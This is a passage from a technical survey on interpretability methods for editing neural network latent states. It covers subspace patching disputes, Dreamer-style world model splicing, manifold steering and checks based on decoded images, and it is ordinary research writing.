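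Whether an unreal state does harm depends on the claim it is used to support. The edited state in case 1 is good evidence that adding the difference vector can change the output to A, but poor evidence about how the network normally recognizes class A. Sometimes a researcher may want to edit in the null-space to check that such edits have no effect.

This makes automatic labels hard to trust. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, uses two thresholds to distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. The software flags an activation more than two standard deviations from the natural average, allowing for correlations. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the edit changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. But a correct edit to a rare situation should be both unusual and effective, so it would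 be labeled pernicious. A dormant change would be labeled harmless because its effect hasn't appeared yet.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Instead of sorting harmful edits from harmless ones, Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence in general. They use a counterfactual-latent (CL) loss from earlier work by Grant. For each edit, the researcher finds natural states that already have the intended values, such as "ball on the right, paddle on the left", and uses one of them or their average as a target, h_CL. The loss is smaller when the edited state is close to the target and points in the same direction:

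```
L_CL    = ½·‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½·cos(ĥ, h_CL)
L_total = L_DAS + ε·L_CL
```

Adding this loss to Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters reduced the earth mover's distance at small values of ε without making the edits less accurate.

They also tested a version that applies the CL loss only to the directions that carry the variables. The synthetic data had ten classes arranged on a grid in two meaningful dimensions, plus 16 dimensions of noise. With ordinary DAS training, the earth mover's distance along the meaningful dimensions was 0.032. Training on the CL loss alone lowered it to 0.007. Edits gave the intended output over 99% of the time with either method.

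Lower divergence was also associated with better transfer. The researchers trained the edits on a tightly spaced group of classes and tested them on a widely spaced group, then did the reverse. Across 30 training runs, an increase of 0.1 in the earth mover's distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy on the group not used for training. But these runs used three different mixtures of losses, so some other difference between the mixtures could explain part of the relationship.

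Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the version of the loss aimed at particular directions has worked only in simple synthetic settings. The loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. They also say they have no principled way to classify divergence as harmful for an arbitrary claim.

The target can also cause problems. If class A in the small network had a single target, the average of its two natural states, the loss would pull edits toward a state that scores 0. This matters less in the synthetic experiment, where each class forms one cluster, and in the Llama experiment, which used a matching natural state generated for each edit. For world models, the larger obstacle is finding natural states with the intended values at all, since a good agent rarely leaves the paddle far from the ball.

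### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a related problem with copying a single direction. Patching along a direction sets the recipient state's component in that direction to the donor's value and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. They argue that this can activate a normally unused pathway when the direction combines two others. The first, a disconnected direction, differs between donor and recipient but has no effect on the output. The second, a dormant direction, could affect the output but stays nearly constant on natural inputs.

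Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

```
hidden = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
```

In a network that outputs its input x, three hidden units hold the values (x, 0, x) and have output weights (0, 2, 1). The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0, and the second is dormant because its value is always 0, so only the third normally affects the output. Suppose the recipient has x = 1, the donor has x = 5, and we patch along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The recipient's hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and its output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the donor's input, but the third unit still holds the recipient's value of 1. The output changed because the patch used the difference between donor and recipient in the disconnected unit to activate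 the dormant one.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2-small on sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction meant to encode which name comes first, then measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared when they patched along it. In one feedforward layer, patching removed 46.7% of the preference. When they first removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights discard, patching removed only 13.5%. Copying the layer's entire activation made the preference slightly stronger. Disconnected directions are easy to find there because the output weights discard at least three quarters of the layer's 3,072 dimensions.

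Patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running sum that carries information between layers, removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name. Dropping the disconnected part of the direction lowered this only to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in bottlenecks like the residual stream, where no information can bypass the edit.

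Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed with this account. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) apply the test to the third unit in the toy network, which both sides agree really carries the input. After they remove the part of its direction that the output weights map to zero, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a direction that is clearly correct.

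The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to unit length to increase the loss, but the hidden state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction affects this network's output and both reduce to it. So the test can't distinguish a genuine direction from a misleading one here. This supports the reply's conclusion, but not its arithmetic.

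Patching along the third unit gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural because the first and third units are equal on every real input. But the mismatch is in a unit that doesn't affect the output. In (3, 2, 1), the second unit contributes 4 of the output's total of 5, even though it is 0 on every real input. In Grant and colleagues' terms, the divergence in (1, 0, 5) is harmless, while (3, 2, 1) uses a hidden pathway.

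Makelov and colleagues admit that even this depends on treating the three units as the network's real parts, because rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" altogether. They think these directions reflect how networks spread information across units, and they expect genuine representations to overlap with directions that later layers ignore.

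They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feedforward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A second experiment, on factual prompts, trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction could have memorized the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

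Both groups find that the residual stream is a good place to look for name order and the feedforward layer a poor one. They disagree about what a successful patch in the feedforward layer would mean. Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument about what the model normally uses. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding an effective direction in the layer isn't evidence of something the layer learned.

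### How often edits use hidden pathways

Nobody knows the mechanism of a large model, so it is hard to count how often edits succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate if an edit pushed later layers outside their normal range. Switching them off showed which edits had depended on them.

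Edits optimized for the right output were especially likely to work through pathways that drive individual units outside their normal range. When distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained on a model with such pathways planted in it, on a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successful edits got most of their effect from those pathways. The DAS training objective doesn't penalize a shortcut that gives the right answer. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on unusual activity in later layers cut the share to under 5%.

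Liu and Chen try to detect such cases without knowing the answer by limiting every later unit to its range in natural runs with the same output, then checking how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway drove single units outside their normal range, but was much less reliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on units outside their normal range. This suggests that edits to these models rarely succeed through hidden pathways, although the check could easily miss unusual combinations of normal values. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only after Liu and Chen barred DAS from using the genuine direction. The risk is therefore probably highest when a researcher searches somewhere that doesn't contain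 the variable and accepts any edit that works.

### Copying z, h or both

A Dreamer-type model's latent state has two parts, a recurrent state h and a stochastic latent z, so the obvious way to splice it is to replace one of them. A researcher could copy z from a donor state in which the ball is on the right and keep the recipient's h. Both parts of this hybrid are real, but the model sampled z given the donor's h, and the recipient's h may imply a different z.

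The donor's z can be extremely improbable given h. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) studies a small DreamerV3 whose z has 32 codes with 32 options each. If h makes the model almost certain about every code, DreamerV3's 1% uniform mixture still gives each unexpected option a probability of about 0.0003. If ten codes in the donor's z contradict h, their joint probability is around 10⁻³⁵, so the hybrid is technically possible but would never occur in practice.

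The same z can also mean different things when paired with different h's. The encoder computes z from both the image and h, so z needs to carry only what h doesn't supply. For example, a value of z might come to mean "the ball is where h predicts". If that z were copied from a donor whose h predicts the ball on the right to a recipient whose h predicts it on the left, the spliced state would place the ball on the left.

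The ball's position may not be in z. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) describes this risk in a DreamerV3-style model that received some slowly changing quantities along with a much more variable distractor. A prediction head that read both h and z could get the quantities from h while z held the distractor, so the study's main head reads only z. Dreamer's policy also reads both h and z, so copying z may not move the paddle if the policy gets the ball's position from h.

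Each way of copying preserves something different:

| Copied from the donor | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| z only | The recipient's memory of past frames and actions | The match between z and h, and whatever else the recipient's z held about the current frame |
| h only | The recipient's current code | The recipient's history, and the match between z and h |
| h and z | The match between z and h | Everything specific to the recipient's latent state |

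Copying only z can also bring along the donor's paddle and bricks, even though it seems like the smallest edit. The model computes the next h from the current h and z together, so after one step the memory also mixes two games.

To reduce the mismatch, a researcher can give the encoder the donor's image together with the recipient's h and let the model sample a new z. That z at least has the form the model uses with this h. But the memory in h still comes from a game in which the ball was just on the left, so the model may treat the image as a sudden jump.

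Oh describes h as capturing long-term temporal structure and z as representing uncertainty and several possible outcomes. Copying only h therefore moves the long-term information. h is also more likely than z to hold the ball's velocity, which a single frame doesn't show. But the recipient's z still describes the recipient's frame, so it may not match the donor's h. Sampling a new z from the prior would fix the mismatch, but the prior depends only on h, so the result would be an imagined state from the donor run with nothing left of the recipient.

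Copying both parts gives a fully natural state, but the researcher then learns little about the recipient. Every later prediction depends only on h, z and the actions, so with the same random draws the model continues the donor run. Copying both is useful only if the donor matches the recipient in everything except the ball. The researcher then has the state they wanted, and copying the parts separately can help show where the policy gets the ball's position.

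Some results are ambiguous even with a matched donor. If the paddle follows the ball after the researcher copies only z, then z carries enough information to move the paddle when paired with this h, provided that no hidden pathway is responsible. If the paddle moves only when the researcher copies both h and z, there are at least two possible explanations. The policy might combine evidence from h and z and not respond to the ball when they conflict, or the hybrid states might be so unusual that the policy's output is meaningless.

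Researchers can also copy only the component of h along a single direction, as Aadithiyan did. The small DreamerV3 had learned to control simulated physical systems such as a pole on a cart, and a linear probe on h detected "confusion", defined as a recent run of poor predictions. Setting the component along the confusion direction to zero lowered the probe's score by 0.586, and replacing it with the component from another real state lowered the score by 0.761. Both changes were more extreme than those from 50 random directions.

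Aadithiyan presents the replacement as a check that avoids synthetic edits. The copied component is real, but the disc argument applies to the rest of h, so the spliced vector may still be one the model never produces. The direction also lies almost entirely outside the 50 directions in which h varies most, where one would expect a dormant direction of the kind Makelov and colleagues describe.

The edit is also almost guaranteed to change the probe's score a lot, because it removes or replaces the component that the probe appears to read. Effects on other parts of the system are better evidence that the model uses that component, and those effects were weaker. In three of five training runs, the edit affected a rule for deciding when to check a real observation. It didn't clearly change the model's next-prediction error in any of the five.

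## Building an edit that the model's dynamics can carry

There are at least seven ways to build an edit, including copying values from a donor run. They need different data and differ in how close they keep the edited state to natural states.

| Method | How it builds the edit | What keeps the result near natural states |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | Pushes the state along the direction from which a linear probe reads the ball's position | Nothing, apart from keeping the push small |
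| Difference of means | Adds the average "ball right" state minus the average "ball left" state | The direction follows a difference that occurs in the data |
| Donor patch | Copies values from a run in which the ball is on the right | Each copied value is natural, though the combination may not be |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Raises or lowers one learned feature and rebuilds the state | The autoencoder learned to rebuild natural states, but not edited ones |
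| Low-rank patch | Adds a mixture of a few directions along which the state moved when the scene really changed | The patch can't leave those directions |
| Path through observed states | Moves along a curve fitted to the average state for each ball position | The curve stays close to the averages |
| Learned generator | Trains a second network to propose whole states | Penalties on states that the world model handles inconsistently |

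### Two directions for the same ball

Probes and differences of means each give a single direction, but the two directions differ when two variables are correlated. Suppose a latent state consists of just two numbers, the ball's position and the paddle's position. Each has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the agent follows the ball with the paddle.

```
covariance of natural states     Σ = [ 1    0.9 ]
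                                     [ 0.9  1   ]
probe direction                  w  = (1, 0)
difference of means              Σw = (1, 0.9)
distance from the average        d(v) = √( vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v )

d(1, 0) = 2.29        d(1, 0.9) = 1
```

The probe direction moves only the ball, while the difference of means also moves the paddle, by 0.9 for every 1 that the ball moves. The distance d accounts for this correlation between ball and paddle. If we start from the average state and move the ball by two standard deviations, the edited state is 4.6 standard deviations from the average when we use the probe direction and 2 when we use the difference of means.

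So the more selective edit is the less natural one here.

The two directions coincide if natural states vary equally in every direction. Some world models are trained to have latents like this, including the one in the next experiment.

### An informal test on Push-T

Push-T is a simulated task in which a circular arm pushes a T-shaped block to a goal. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, Kabeli tried to edit the arm and the block in LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding model with 15 million parameters. This was one person's informal project, and Kabeli evaluated the edits on ten frames, all with the arm and block near the center. The project is still useful because Kabeli tried several editing methods on the same model.

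Kabeli edited only the encoder and left the predictor unchanged, so the test shows whether an edit changes the current state selectively, but not whether the predictor carries the change into later states. Five small networks predicted the arm's position, the block's position and the block's angle from the latent state, with an R² of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. Kabeli scored each edit by how much it changed the intended quantity compared with everything else. An edit that changes everything equally scores about 1.

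Directions from ridge regression, a linear probe that penalizes large coefficients, worked most consistently. They moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels, and larger pushes moved it further. Directions from differences of means never scored much above 2. Ridge regression may have done better because the activations Kabeli edited were not evenly spread, so editing along the difference of means also produced correlated changes. This seems more likely than Kabeli's guess that the advantage came partly from the model's training penalty, which pushes the embeddings toward an even spread in all directions, because with a perfectly even spread the two methods would find the same direction.

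Donor patches looked useless at first because changes in the block's angle swamped the change in the arm. Once Kabeli required the donor's block to have the same angle as the recipient's, a patch that moved the arm left scored 5.49.

Sparse-autoencoder features failed as a way to edit the block's vertical position. Of the five features that best predicted it, only two tracked it more closely than they tracked any other quantity. The other three mainly tracked the block's horizontal position or its distance from the arm. Removing the supposed vertical-position features changed other quantities more than the vertical position. Using larger autoencoders or changing several features at once didn't help. Some of these autoencoders reconstructed activations with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee usable features.

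Good probe results didn't guarantee good edits either. A linear probe recovered the block's horizontal position with an R² of 0.73 in the first of the encoder's 12 layers, but edits were no more selective than a random baseline until about the ninth layer, then improved sharply at the tenth.

No method moved the block selectively. Every edit that moved it sideways also moved the arm by nearly as much.

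### Following a curve of observed states

Editing along a single direction works badly when the natural states lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, for example, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each of the seven answers. The averages form a loop, with the days in order.

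Suppose the loop were a perfect circle and a researcher wanted to move the state from Monday to Thursday. The halfway point of a straight line between them would be only 0.22 radii from the center of the circle, and about 0.8 radii from even the nearest day. Manifold steering avoids this gap by fitting a smooth curve through the averages and moving along it. If s(u) is the activation at position u on the curve, the two paths are:

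```
straight path    h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁
manifold path    h(t) = s( (1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁ )
```

The model's answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line probability jumped between days that aren't neighbors. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's unedited output distributions and summed the outputs' distances from it at 50 points on each path. For weekdays the total was 0.34 with manifold steering and 0.93 with the straight line. Across this and three similar tasks, about months, letters and ages, outputs on the straight line strayed about 2.8 times as far on average as those with manifold steering.

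Some of this gap may come from how much of the activation each edit replaced rather than from the curve. The manifold edit replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight edit overwrote all of it. A fairer comparison would have replaced the same components in both.

A second experiment also supports the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for the activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than straight lines did. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

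They also tried the method on a small recurrent world model of Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb out of a valley. They grouped the encoder's activations from 100 runs by ranges of the car's position, averaged each group, and fitted a curve through the averages. As they moved along the curve, the car in the decoded frames moved smoothly uphill. When they followed a straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. The next section discusses how strong decoded frames are as evidence.

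The numerical result for Mountain Car is weaker than it looks. Distances between the model's "outputs" had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve and 0.06 with straight-line distances. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated these outputs, which were probabilities for the car's position, from each activation's distance to the position averages. The curve passes through the same averages, so much of the agreement follows from how the outputs were calculated.

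On a curve of average Breakout states, the paddle would again move with the ball. A surface with one coordinate for the ball and another for the paddle would let an edit move either one separately. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a two-coordinate surface to a 5 × 5 grid of words whose layout a language model had learned from its prompt. Moving along one dimension of the grid barely changed the position along the other. For Breakout, though, the part of the surface where the ball and the paddle are far apart would be mostly extrapolated.

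The method also requires the value of the edited quantity in each observed state. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) avoids this by learning the surface from unlabeled data with an autoencoder.

A straight edit may be good enough if it is small. In synthetic data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that stronger edits moved points further from the natural ones. A curved method helped most where the data curved sharply, and its edits there strayed about a third as far from the natural points as straight edits did.

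### Generating a state from scratch

Another option is to create a complete new state. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) started a world model's rollouts from random latent states to make the policy's training more varied. *Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is built on DreamerV3, replaced the random states with the output of a trained generator.

The generator takes a stored state and some random noise and proposes a new starting state, s′. Its training favors states that could lead to high reward or about which the world model is uncertain. Left alone, it would tend to find states that merely exploit errors in the world model, so Xu and colleagues subtract a penalty:

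```
penalty = H( p(next state | s′, a) ) + KL( Enc(Dec(s′)) ‖ s′ )
```

The first term is the entropy of the next prediction, which is high when the world model spreads probability over many possible next states. The second term measures how much s′ changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again.

The full system learned 1.67 times faster than DreamerV3 on average across 20 simulated control tasks. Without the penalty, it did not beat DreamerV3. The penalty helps training, but better scores don't show that the generated states are natural. A world model can make a near-certain prediction from an impossible state. The second term also misses any error that remains after the state is decoded and re-encoded. For example, a state with two balls might decode to a picture of two balls and then encode back to the same state.

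Mind Dreamer also isn't designed to explain an agent's behavior. Its generator picks states that help with training, but explaining behavior requires making a particular change and holding everything else fixed. A researcher could add a term that rewards "ball on the right" and keep the penalty. The entropy term would then discourage edited states where the next step really is uncertain, and some of those states may be interesting.

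### One patch and twelve unaided steps

A good edit also has to lead to the right future. Liu and Chen's collision study tests this by comparing the 12 steps after a patch with an exact simulation of the changed scene.

Two circles move around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. The world model receives their noisy positions and velocities as numbers, not images. Its recurrent state is deterministic and has 192 dimensions, 64 for each object and 64 for the scene as a whole. In the main experiments, half of the training examples were ordinary trajectories. The other half had the same history up to a certain frame, where one component of one object's velocity changed.

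Before they tried any patch, Liu and Chen ran the model in three ways that had to succeed first.

The factual route starts from the ordinary state, to check that the model can predict the unchanged future.

In the native-counterfactual route, the model receives the changed velocity as part of its normal observation at frame 7 and then runs unaided. If this fails, the model can't predict the changed future even when it is given the change directly, so a failed patch would be little evidence that the patch itself is flawed.

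The full-difference route subtracts the factual state from the native-counterfactual state and adds the whole difference to the factual state. This reproduces the native-counterfactual state exactly, so it tests only whether the code for inserting an edit works.

All three routes passed on three newly trained models that Liu and Chen had not used to develop the method. They measured coverage, the share of test cases that met every requirement for accuracy, for leaving other quantities unchanged, and for obeying the simulated physics. The lowest coverage for the first two routes was 0.922, above the required 0.80.

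To build the patch, they collected 1,024 differences between native-counterfactual and factual states. A singular value decomposition then found the directions that account for most of those differences. Finally, they fitted a regression that predicts how far to move along each direction:

```
δ = U₄ · c
c = W · (requested velocity change, current positions and velocities) + b
```

The columns of U₄ are the four main directions, and c holds the four distances. For a new edit, the regression uses the true positions and velocities of both objects, but not the native-counterfactual state. A researcher with a video model would have to estimate those positions and velocities first.

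Liu and Chen tried patches with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more directions, and four was the smallest number that passed. The edit involves four velocity components, two for each object, so it should need about four directions if the state responds roughly linearly. Liu and Chen caution that this doesn't make the state itself four-dimensional.

They tested cases with and without a collision ahead separately, because a patch could easily get straight-line motion right and collisions wrong. Coverage on the three new models was:

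| Model | No collision ahead | Collision ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.914 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 0.711 | 0.973 |

The third model fell short of 0.80 when there was no collision. Liu and Chen had decided in advance that two of the three models had to pass both tests, so the method still met their standard. Patches fitted at frame 7 also met this standard when inserted unchanged at frames 5, 6, 8 and 9.

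The comparisons were no patch, a random patch of the same size, a patch for the wrong object and a patch at the wrong time. All four gave the expected results, and the random patch failed on all three models.

The controls matter because the accuracy limits are fairly loose. The edits changed velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. Under the published limits, when there is no collision ahead, a model that was unaffected by the edit but otherwise accurate would pass for the two smaller changes and fail only for the largest. A high pass rate on small edits is therefore weak evidence that the model responds to them, unless the controls do clearly worse.

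Liu and Chen also fitted a linear approximation to one step of the model and measured how much of the response to a push along the four directions stays within those directions. Measured by squared size, 1.6% to 2.8% stayed, which is close to the 2.1% (4/192) expected if the response were spread evenly over all 192 dimensions. So the four directions are a good place to insert an edit, but after one step its effect is spread across the whole state. A researcher who tracked only those four directions could wrongly conclude that the edit had disappeared.

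### Edits to position

Liu and Chen had no comparable success with position in the same study. They shifted one object by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units in an arena where its center can move across 9.5 units. The intended patch met the raw accuracy limits in all three models, but so did a random patch and no patch at all. In all three models, the intended patch also failed the comparison with a patch for the wrong object.

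The shifts were probably too small for the test to detect. The largest shift amounts to an error of at most 0.36 on the scale that Liu and Chen used for the velocity edits, which is below the strictest limit on the edited quantity, 0.39. If the same limits applied to position, a model that ignored the edit would have passed.

So we don't know whether this method can edit position. This gap matters because moving a ball from left to right means editing its position.

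### Does the training data limit what can be edited?

Kabeli thinks edits couldn't move the block in Push-T because of the training data. The block moves only when the arm pushes it, so no training sequence shows it moving alone. The encoder never had to separate the block from the arm, and Kabeli concludes that no edit to the trained model can separate them.

This is plausible as part of the explanation, but the conclusion is too strong. The encoder reads one frame at a time, and a single frame shows where things are, not how they got there. Variation in the block's position for the same arm position matters more directly, and that could occur across games even if the block never moves by itself. The shared motion may still have affected the encoder, because it trained together with a predictor that saw several frames.

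The encoder also seems to keep the arm and the block at least partly separate. Kabeli's networks read both positions accurately, and some edits moved the arm without moving the block much. Correlation alone can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

If linear probes for the two positions use different directions, some edit must change the block's reading without changing the arm's. The researcher can find it by taking the block's direction and removing the part that overlaps with the arm's:

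```
d = w_block − ( (w_block · w_arm) / (w_arm · w_arm) ) · w_arm
```

Kabeli doesn't report trying this. The resulting state might be unnatural, and the readings might change differently in a nonlinear network, but trying it would test more directly whether the two can be separated.

Liu and Chen's native-counterfactual route suggests another test that needs no retraining. The researcher would draw a frame in which only the block has moved and pass it through the encoder. If the networks' outputs show that the block moved and the arm stayed put, the encoder can represent the change, and the problem lies with the editing methods. If they show that the arm moved too, Kabeli's explanation looks much more plausible. Kabeli suggests a more demanding check, further training on frames with the arm and block placed independently, but has not run it.

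Liu and Chen did vary the training data across three groups of three models, keeping the architecture and the number of examples the same. Then they changed both velocity components of one object at once. In one test the model observed the change, and in the other it received a patch built only from examples in which a single component changed.

| Training data | Coverage when the model observes the change | Error when the model observes the change | Error with a patch |
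|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories only | 0.881 | 0.179 | Not tested |
| Also changes to one component | 0.957 | 0.130 | 0.157 |
| Also changes to one or both components | 0.961 | 0.050 | 0.125 |

The values 0.179, 0.130 and 0.050 are errors when the model observes the change, so they don't measure how much edits to the latent state improved. Between the last two rows, that error fell by about 62%, while the error with a patch fell by only about 20%. The comparison is rough because Liu and Chen describe the error with an observed change as the error at the final step, and the error with a patch as the error of the rollout.

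One reason broader training might help is that the patch treats a change to both components as the sum of two single changes. Liu and Chen measured how far the state's real response departs from that sum, with 0 meaning perfect addition. The departure fell from 0.858 to 0.624 to 0.495 across the three groups, although some individual models went against the trend.

The models trained only on ordinary trajectories, without these artificial velocity changes, still had a coverage of 0.881. A model therefore doesn't always need training on a particular kind of change to respond to it correctly.

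That doesn't refute Kabeli's explanation, which concerns a different gap in the training data. Liu and Chen varied whether the data included sudden changes, such as an object whose velocity jumps at frame 7. Kabeli's explanation concerns a lack of independent variation, such as blocks in many places while the arm is in one place. Liu and Chen's ordinary trajectories probably already had independent variation, with many combinations of horizontal and vertical velocity. The Push-T experiment had no second model with different training data for comparison.

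Liu and Chen also didn't run the patch test on the models trained only on ordinary trajectories. Testing them would have shown whether a patch can work without any training on changed scenes, which is the usual situation for researchers studying a world model that someone else trained. Mind Dreamer doesn't fill this gap, because it trains the policy on generated states but still trains the world model on stored experience.

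A better experiment would train copies of one model, each on data with a different correlation between arm and block, from zero to nearly perfect. The researcher would show each copy a moved block and, separately, patch the same change into its latent state. If both responses get worse as the correlation rises, the training data limits what the model can represent. If only the response to the patch gets worse, the model can represent the change and the researcher needs a better way to build the edit.

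## Decoding the edited state and what a clean picture proves

The easiest way to check an edited state is to decode it into an image and look at it. If the edit was meant to move a ball to the right and the image shows only that change, the edit seems to have worked. This check catches crude failures, but a state can decode to a perfect picture and still lead the policy to act as if the scene were different.

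### Reading the picture and the heads

The researcher first decodes the unedited state and compares the picture with the real frame. If the ball is already missing or misplaced, the decoder can't be used to judge this edit. Next, they decode the edited state and subtract one decoded picture from the other. Only the pixels at the ball's old and new positions should differ.

Then they run the reward, continue and value heads on both states and compare the outputs with predictions they wrote down in advance. Moving a midair ball away from the paddle shouldn't change the predicted reward or the chance that the episode continues at this step, but it should lower the value because the agent is now more likely to miss. A jump in the predicted reward would suggest that the edit changed something else too, perhaps the bricks.

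Small objects are a problem for this check. DreamerV2 sums squared errors over all 4,096 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, so leaving out a one-pixel ball adds very little to the total. Hafner and colleagues suspect that this explains DreamerV2's poor results on Video Pinball, where the ball is that small. If an edit to such a ball leaves the picture unchanged, the edit may have failed, or the model may never draw the ball properly.

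Still, decoded pictures are a better guide to DreamerV2's latent state than to that of many other models, because DreamerV2 learned its latent state mostly by reconstructing images. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from influencing the latent state, the agent's average score across Atari games fell from 0.25 to 0.01, where 1 matches the human world record. Blocking the reward loss in the same way lowered the score only to 0.24.

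### Training a decoder afterwards

Joint-embedding models have no decoder, so researchers freeze the trained world model, collect its latents for many frames, and train a separate decoder to turn each latent back into its frame. The decoder in *H-JEPA* (2026) starts from a 16 × 16 grid of learned queries, one for each patch of the image. The queries pull information from a single latent through four attention layers, and a final layer turns each query into pixels. Because the world model is frozen, training the decoder can't change what the latent contains. But the world model wasn't trained to make its latents easy to decode into images.

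The latents used to train the decoder also matter. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a decoder on the encoder's outputs, then ran it unchanged on the predictor's outputs. *Qantara* (2026) trained its decoder on predicted latents, which makes that decoder a closer match for an edit partway through a rollout. Neither paper trained its decoder on edited latents.

Some decoders are designed to add content. *RoboJEPA* (2026) uses a diffusion model to produce smooth video from latents that cover only every fourth frame, so the decoder has to generate the three frames in between.

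### Why a clean picture is weak evidence

The sharpness of a decoded picture depends partly on how the decoder was trained. Suppose an edit erases the ball's position, so that left and right are equally likely. A decoder trained with squared error will tend to produce the average, two half-bright balls. A diffusion decoder will tend to produce one sharp ball, which will be on the side the researcher wanted half the time. Decoding the same latent several times with different noise would reveal that the position was lost.

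A decoder can also draw objects that the latent holds little or no information about. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained a joint-embedding model, LeWAM, on robot tasks with irrelevant moving objects in view. In one task, Lift, these were two gray boxes. Linear probes couldn't recover the boxes' positions from the latent (R² of 0.00), yet a decoder trained afterwards sometimes drew a box, but in the wrong place. Hegde and colleagues attribute this to the decoder hallucinating.

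The decoder could plausibly have learned to draw the boxes regardless of the latent, because every training frame contained them. But the probe evidence is slightly less clear than the R² suggests, because the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.16 with the true positions, and a nonlinear probe might have found more.

Content invented by the decoder undermines the check that nothing else changed. If an edit to the ball also erased the information about the bricks, the decoder might fill in a typical wall, and the picture would look fine. Very powerful decoders may hardly use the latent. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) discusses sequence models in which the latent code generally went unused unless researchers weakened the decoder.

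The opposite gap is just as serious, because the policy or the dynamics may use information that the picture doesn't show. For example, two latents with the ball in the same place but moving in opposite directions can decode to the same image. An edit that shifts the ball to the right and also reverses its direction of motion would still pass a check of the decoded image. Decoding a few more steps of the rollout would reveal the reversal.

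These problems limit what we can learn from the decoded Mountain Car frames in the previous section. The fitted curve probably stays close to states the decoder can draw, so we would expect clear pictures whether or not the dynamics treat those states as real positions. The blur along the straight line is some evidence that the line goes off-distribution, but blur has other causes.

### When the picture is blurry

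In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on LeWorldModel's frozen latents for two tasks. In TwoRooms, where an agent passes through a doorway between two rooms, the decoder's squared error was 324 times smaller than the error from always showing the average image. In Push-T, it was only 3.7 times smaller on fresh frames. It was 7.1 times smaller in an easier test that used frames from the same pool as the training frames, so decoders are worth testing on separate episodes.

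To tell a weak decoder from a bad prediction, some researchers compare three pictures: the real frame, the same frame after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. They attribute any difference between the first two to the decoder, and any further difference in the third to the world model.

In TwoRooms, the first two decoded pictures matched the real environment. The third showed the agent stuck at the wall while the real agent went through the doorway, so the world model was wrong. In Push-T, the second picture was already blurry, and Bansal and colleagues warn against treating that blur as evidence about the model.

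The first two pictures may differ because the decoder failed to draw a detail or because the encoder had already discarded it. A probe can help tell which. Kabeli's small networks accurately read the block's position and angle from LeWorldModel, so if a decoded block has an unclear angle, the decoder is the more likely cause.

For an edit, the researcher would add a fourth picture, the decoded edited state, and compare it with the second picture instead of the real frame. This removes the decoder's usual errors, but not any extra errors it makes on unfamiliar latents.

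### Encoding the picture again

A stricter test sends the picture back through the encoder, as Mind Dreamer's training penalty does. For an edit to z in a Dreamer-type model, the steps are:

```
decode       x̂  = Dec(h, z_edit)
re-encode    z′ ~ q(z | h, x̂)
compare      z′ with z_edit
```

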